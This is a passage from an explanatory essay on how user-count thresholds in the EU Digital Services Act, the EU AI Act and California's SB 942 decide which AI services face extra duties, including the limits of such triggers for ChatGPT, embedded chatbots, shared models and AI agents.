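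For ChatGPT, it no longer matters whether OpenAI counts all users or only those who search, since both figures are far above 45 million. A smaller chatbot could avoid the duties by counting only users who search. If it had 60 million EU users and 30% of them never triggered a search, it would count 42 million and stay below the threshold.

Lorente and Gardhouse would count all ChatGPT users toward the 45 million threshold. They point out that ChatGPT determines automatically when to search, and they cite an estimate that it searches for 46% of prompts. They also argue that a model answering from its training does much the same job as a search engine, because it was trained on much of the internet.

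The argument from training stretches the definition too far to be convincing on its own, because users count only if they see indexed information, and a model's parameters are not an index in the ordinary sense. The argument from automatic searching is stronger, because people may not know whether an answer draws on a search. But OpenAI evidently can separate its search users from the rest, which Zalando could not do.

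A chatbot company could also lower its count by making users press a button to search the web, since fewer people would then search. This would be a definitional exit, and users would get more out-of-date answers.

Even if ChatGPT has enough users for the duties to apply, they may not cover ordinary conversations. In Stan's example, asking ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but discussing whom to vote for may not, even though false claims could do more damage in the discussion.

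Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the designation could be read more broadly. OpenAI has to assess risks from its search engine's "related systems", which they think could include the chat function. They also note that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Commission had not published the decision by early November, so its scope remains unsettled.

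An AI tool can also come under the top tier because it is built into a large platform. X has 115.1 million EU users, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into its chatbot, Grok, and its systems for recommending posts. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been built into a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). A new chatbot with 2 million users could therefore face scrutiny if it were part of a large platform but not if it were a separate app, which gives its owner a reason to launch it separately.

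### Ten thousand businesses, or a million visitors

Two laws written specifically for AI use much lower numbers, and they count different things:

| Law | Who counts | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | 45 million | Extra duties after designation |
| EU AI Act | Registered business users established in the EU | 10,000 | A presumption that the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach |
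| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | Monthly visitors or users | More than 1 million | Duties to help people recognise AI-made media |

The AI Act's figure of 10,000 business users is only one of the factors the Commission considers when it designates a general-purpose model below the computing threshold. Each business that can use the model counts once, so a self-employed translator adds as much to the total as a bank with 100,000 employees. Consumers are not included, but the number of registered end users is a separate factor. The provider can get both numbers from its customer accounts, unless anyone can download the model.

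California's law applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state. The provider must offer a free tool that detects whether its system made or altered an image, video or recording, and must put a hidden marker in such content. It must also give users the option of adding a visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The duties do not cover text. Legislators moved the start date from January to August 2026.

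The statute doesn't specify whether the million users must be Californians or how many months to average them over, and it doesn't require providers to publish the number. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a provider without a detection tool is below the threshold or breaking the law, much as researchers could not interpret the missing audits in New York.

A provider can pass a million users while still a small firm. A detection tool that costs $300,000 a year to build and run would cost about 27 cents per monthly user for a provider with 1.1 million users and 0.3 cents for one with 100 million. The law has no separate exemption based on staff or revenue.

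SB 942 also affects some businesses below the threshold through their contracts. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add the hidden marker. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A three-person design studio that builds a licensed model into its own app therefore has to leave this ability intact.

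### Where the number of users tracks harm

Reach is a good guide to the total harm a service does when each user has some chance of being harmed. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice that harms one user in 100,000 each month, it harms 450 people a month if it has 45 million users, but only about one person every two months if it has 45,000. The General Court reasoned similarly in Zalando's case, noting that a very large marketplace can expose a significant part of the EU's population to dangerous or illegal products.

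The same reasoning fails for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. One user may be enough to cause the harm, and a model with 200 users is far below all three thresholds. A developer could also keep its most capable model for its own staff, so that the model would have almost no users. Computing power and capability tests are better triggers for these risks because they do not depend on how many people use the model.

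Duties that depend on reach also start late. ChatGPT search averaged at least 120 million EU users for more than a year before its extra duties were due to begin. SB 942 applies without waiting for a designation, but only after a provider has attracted a million users. The delay matters more for safety tests, which a company could have done before release, than for audits and researcher access, which need a service in use.

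The DSA counts the users of each service, not of the model behind it. If 1,000 companies build chatbots on the same model and each has 100,000 EU users, a fault in the model could affect up to 100 million people without any chatbot coming near 45 million users. Counting users per model would close this gap, but the model's provider would need figures from all 1,000 companies and a way to avoid counting anyone twice.

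AI agents may weaken the trigger further. A company that runs 10,000 agents to buy goods, send messages or write software may have only one account. If agents do more of the work, the number of users will become a worse measure of how much an AI system is doing.
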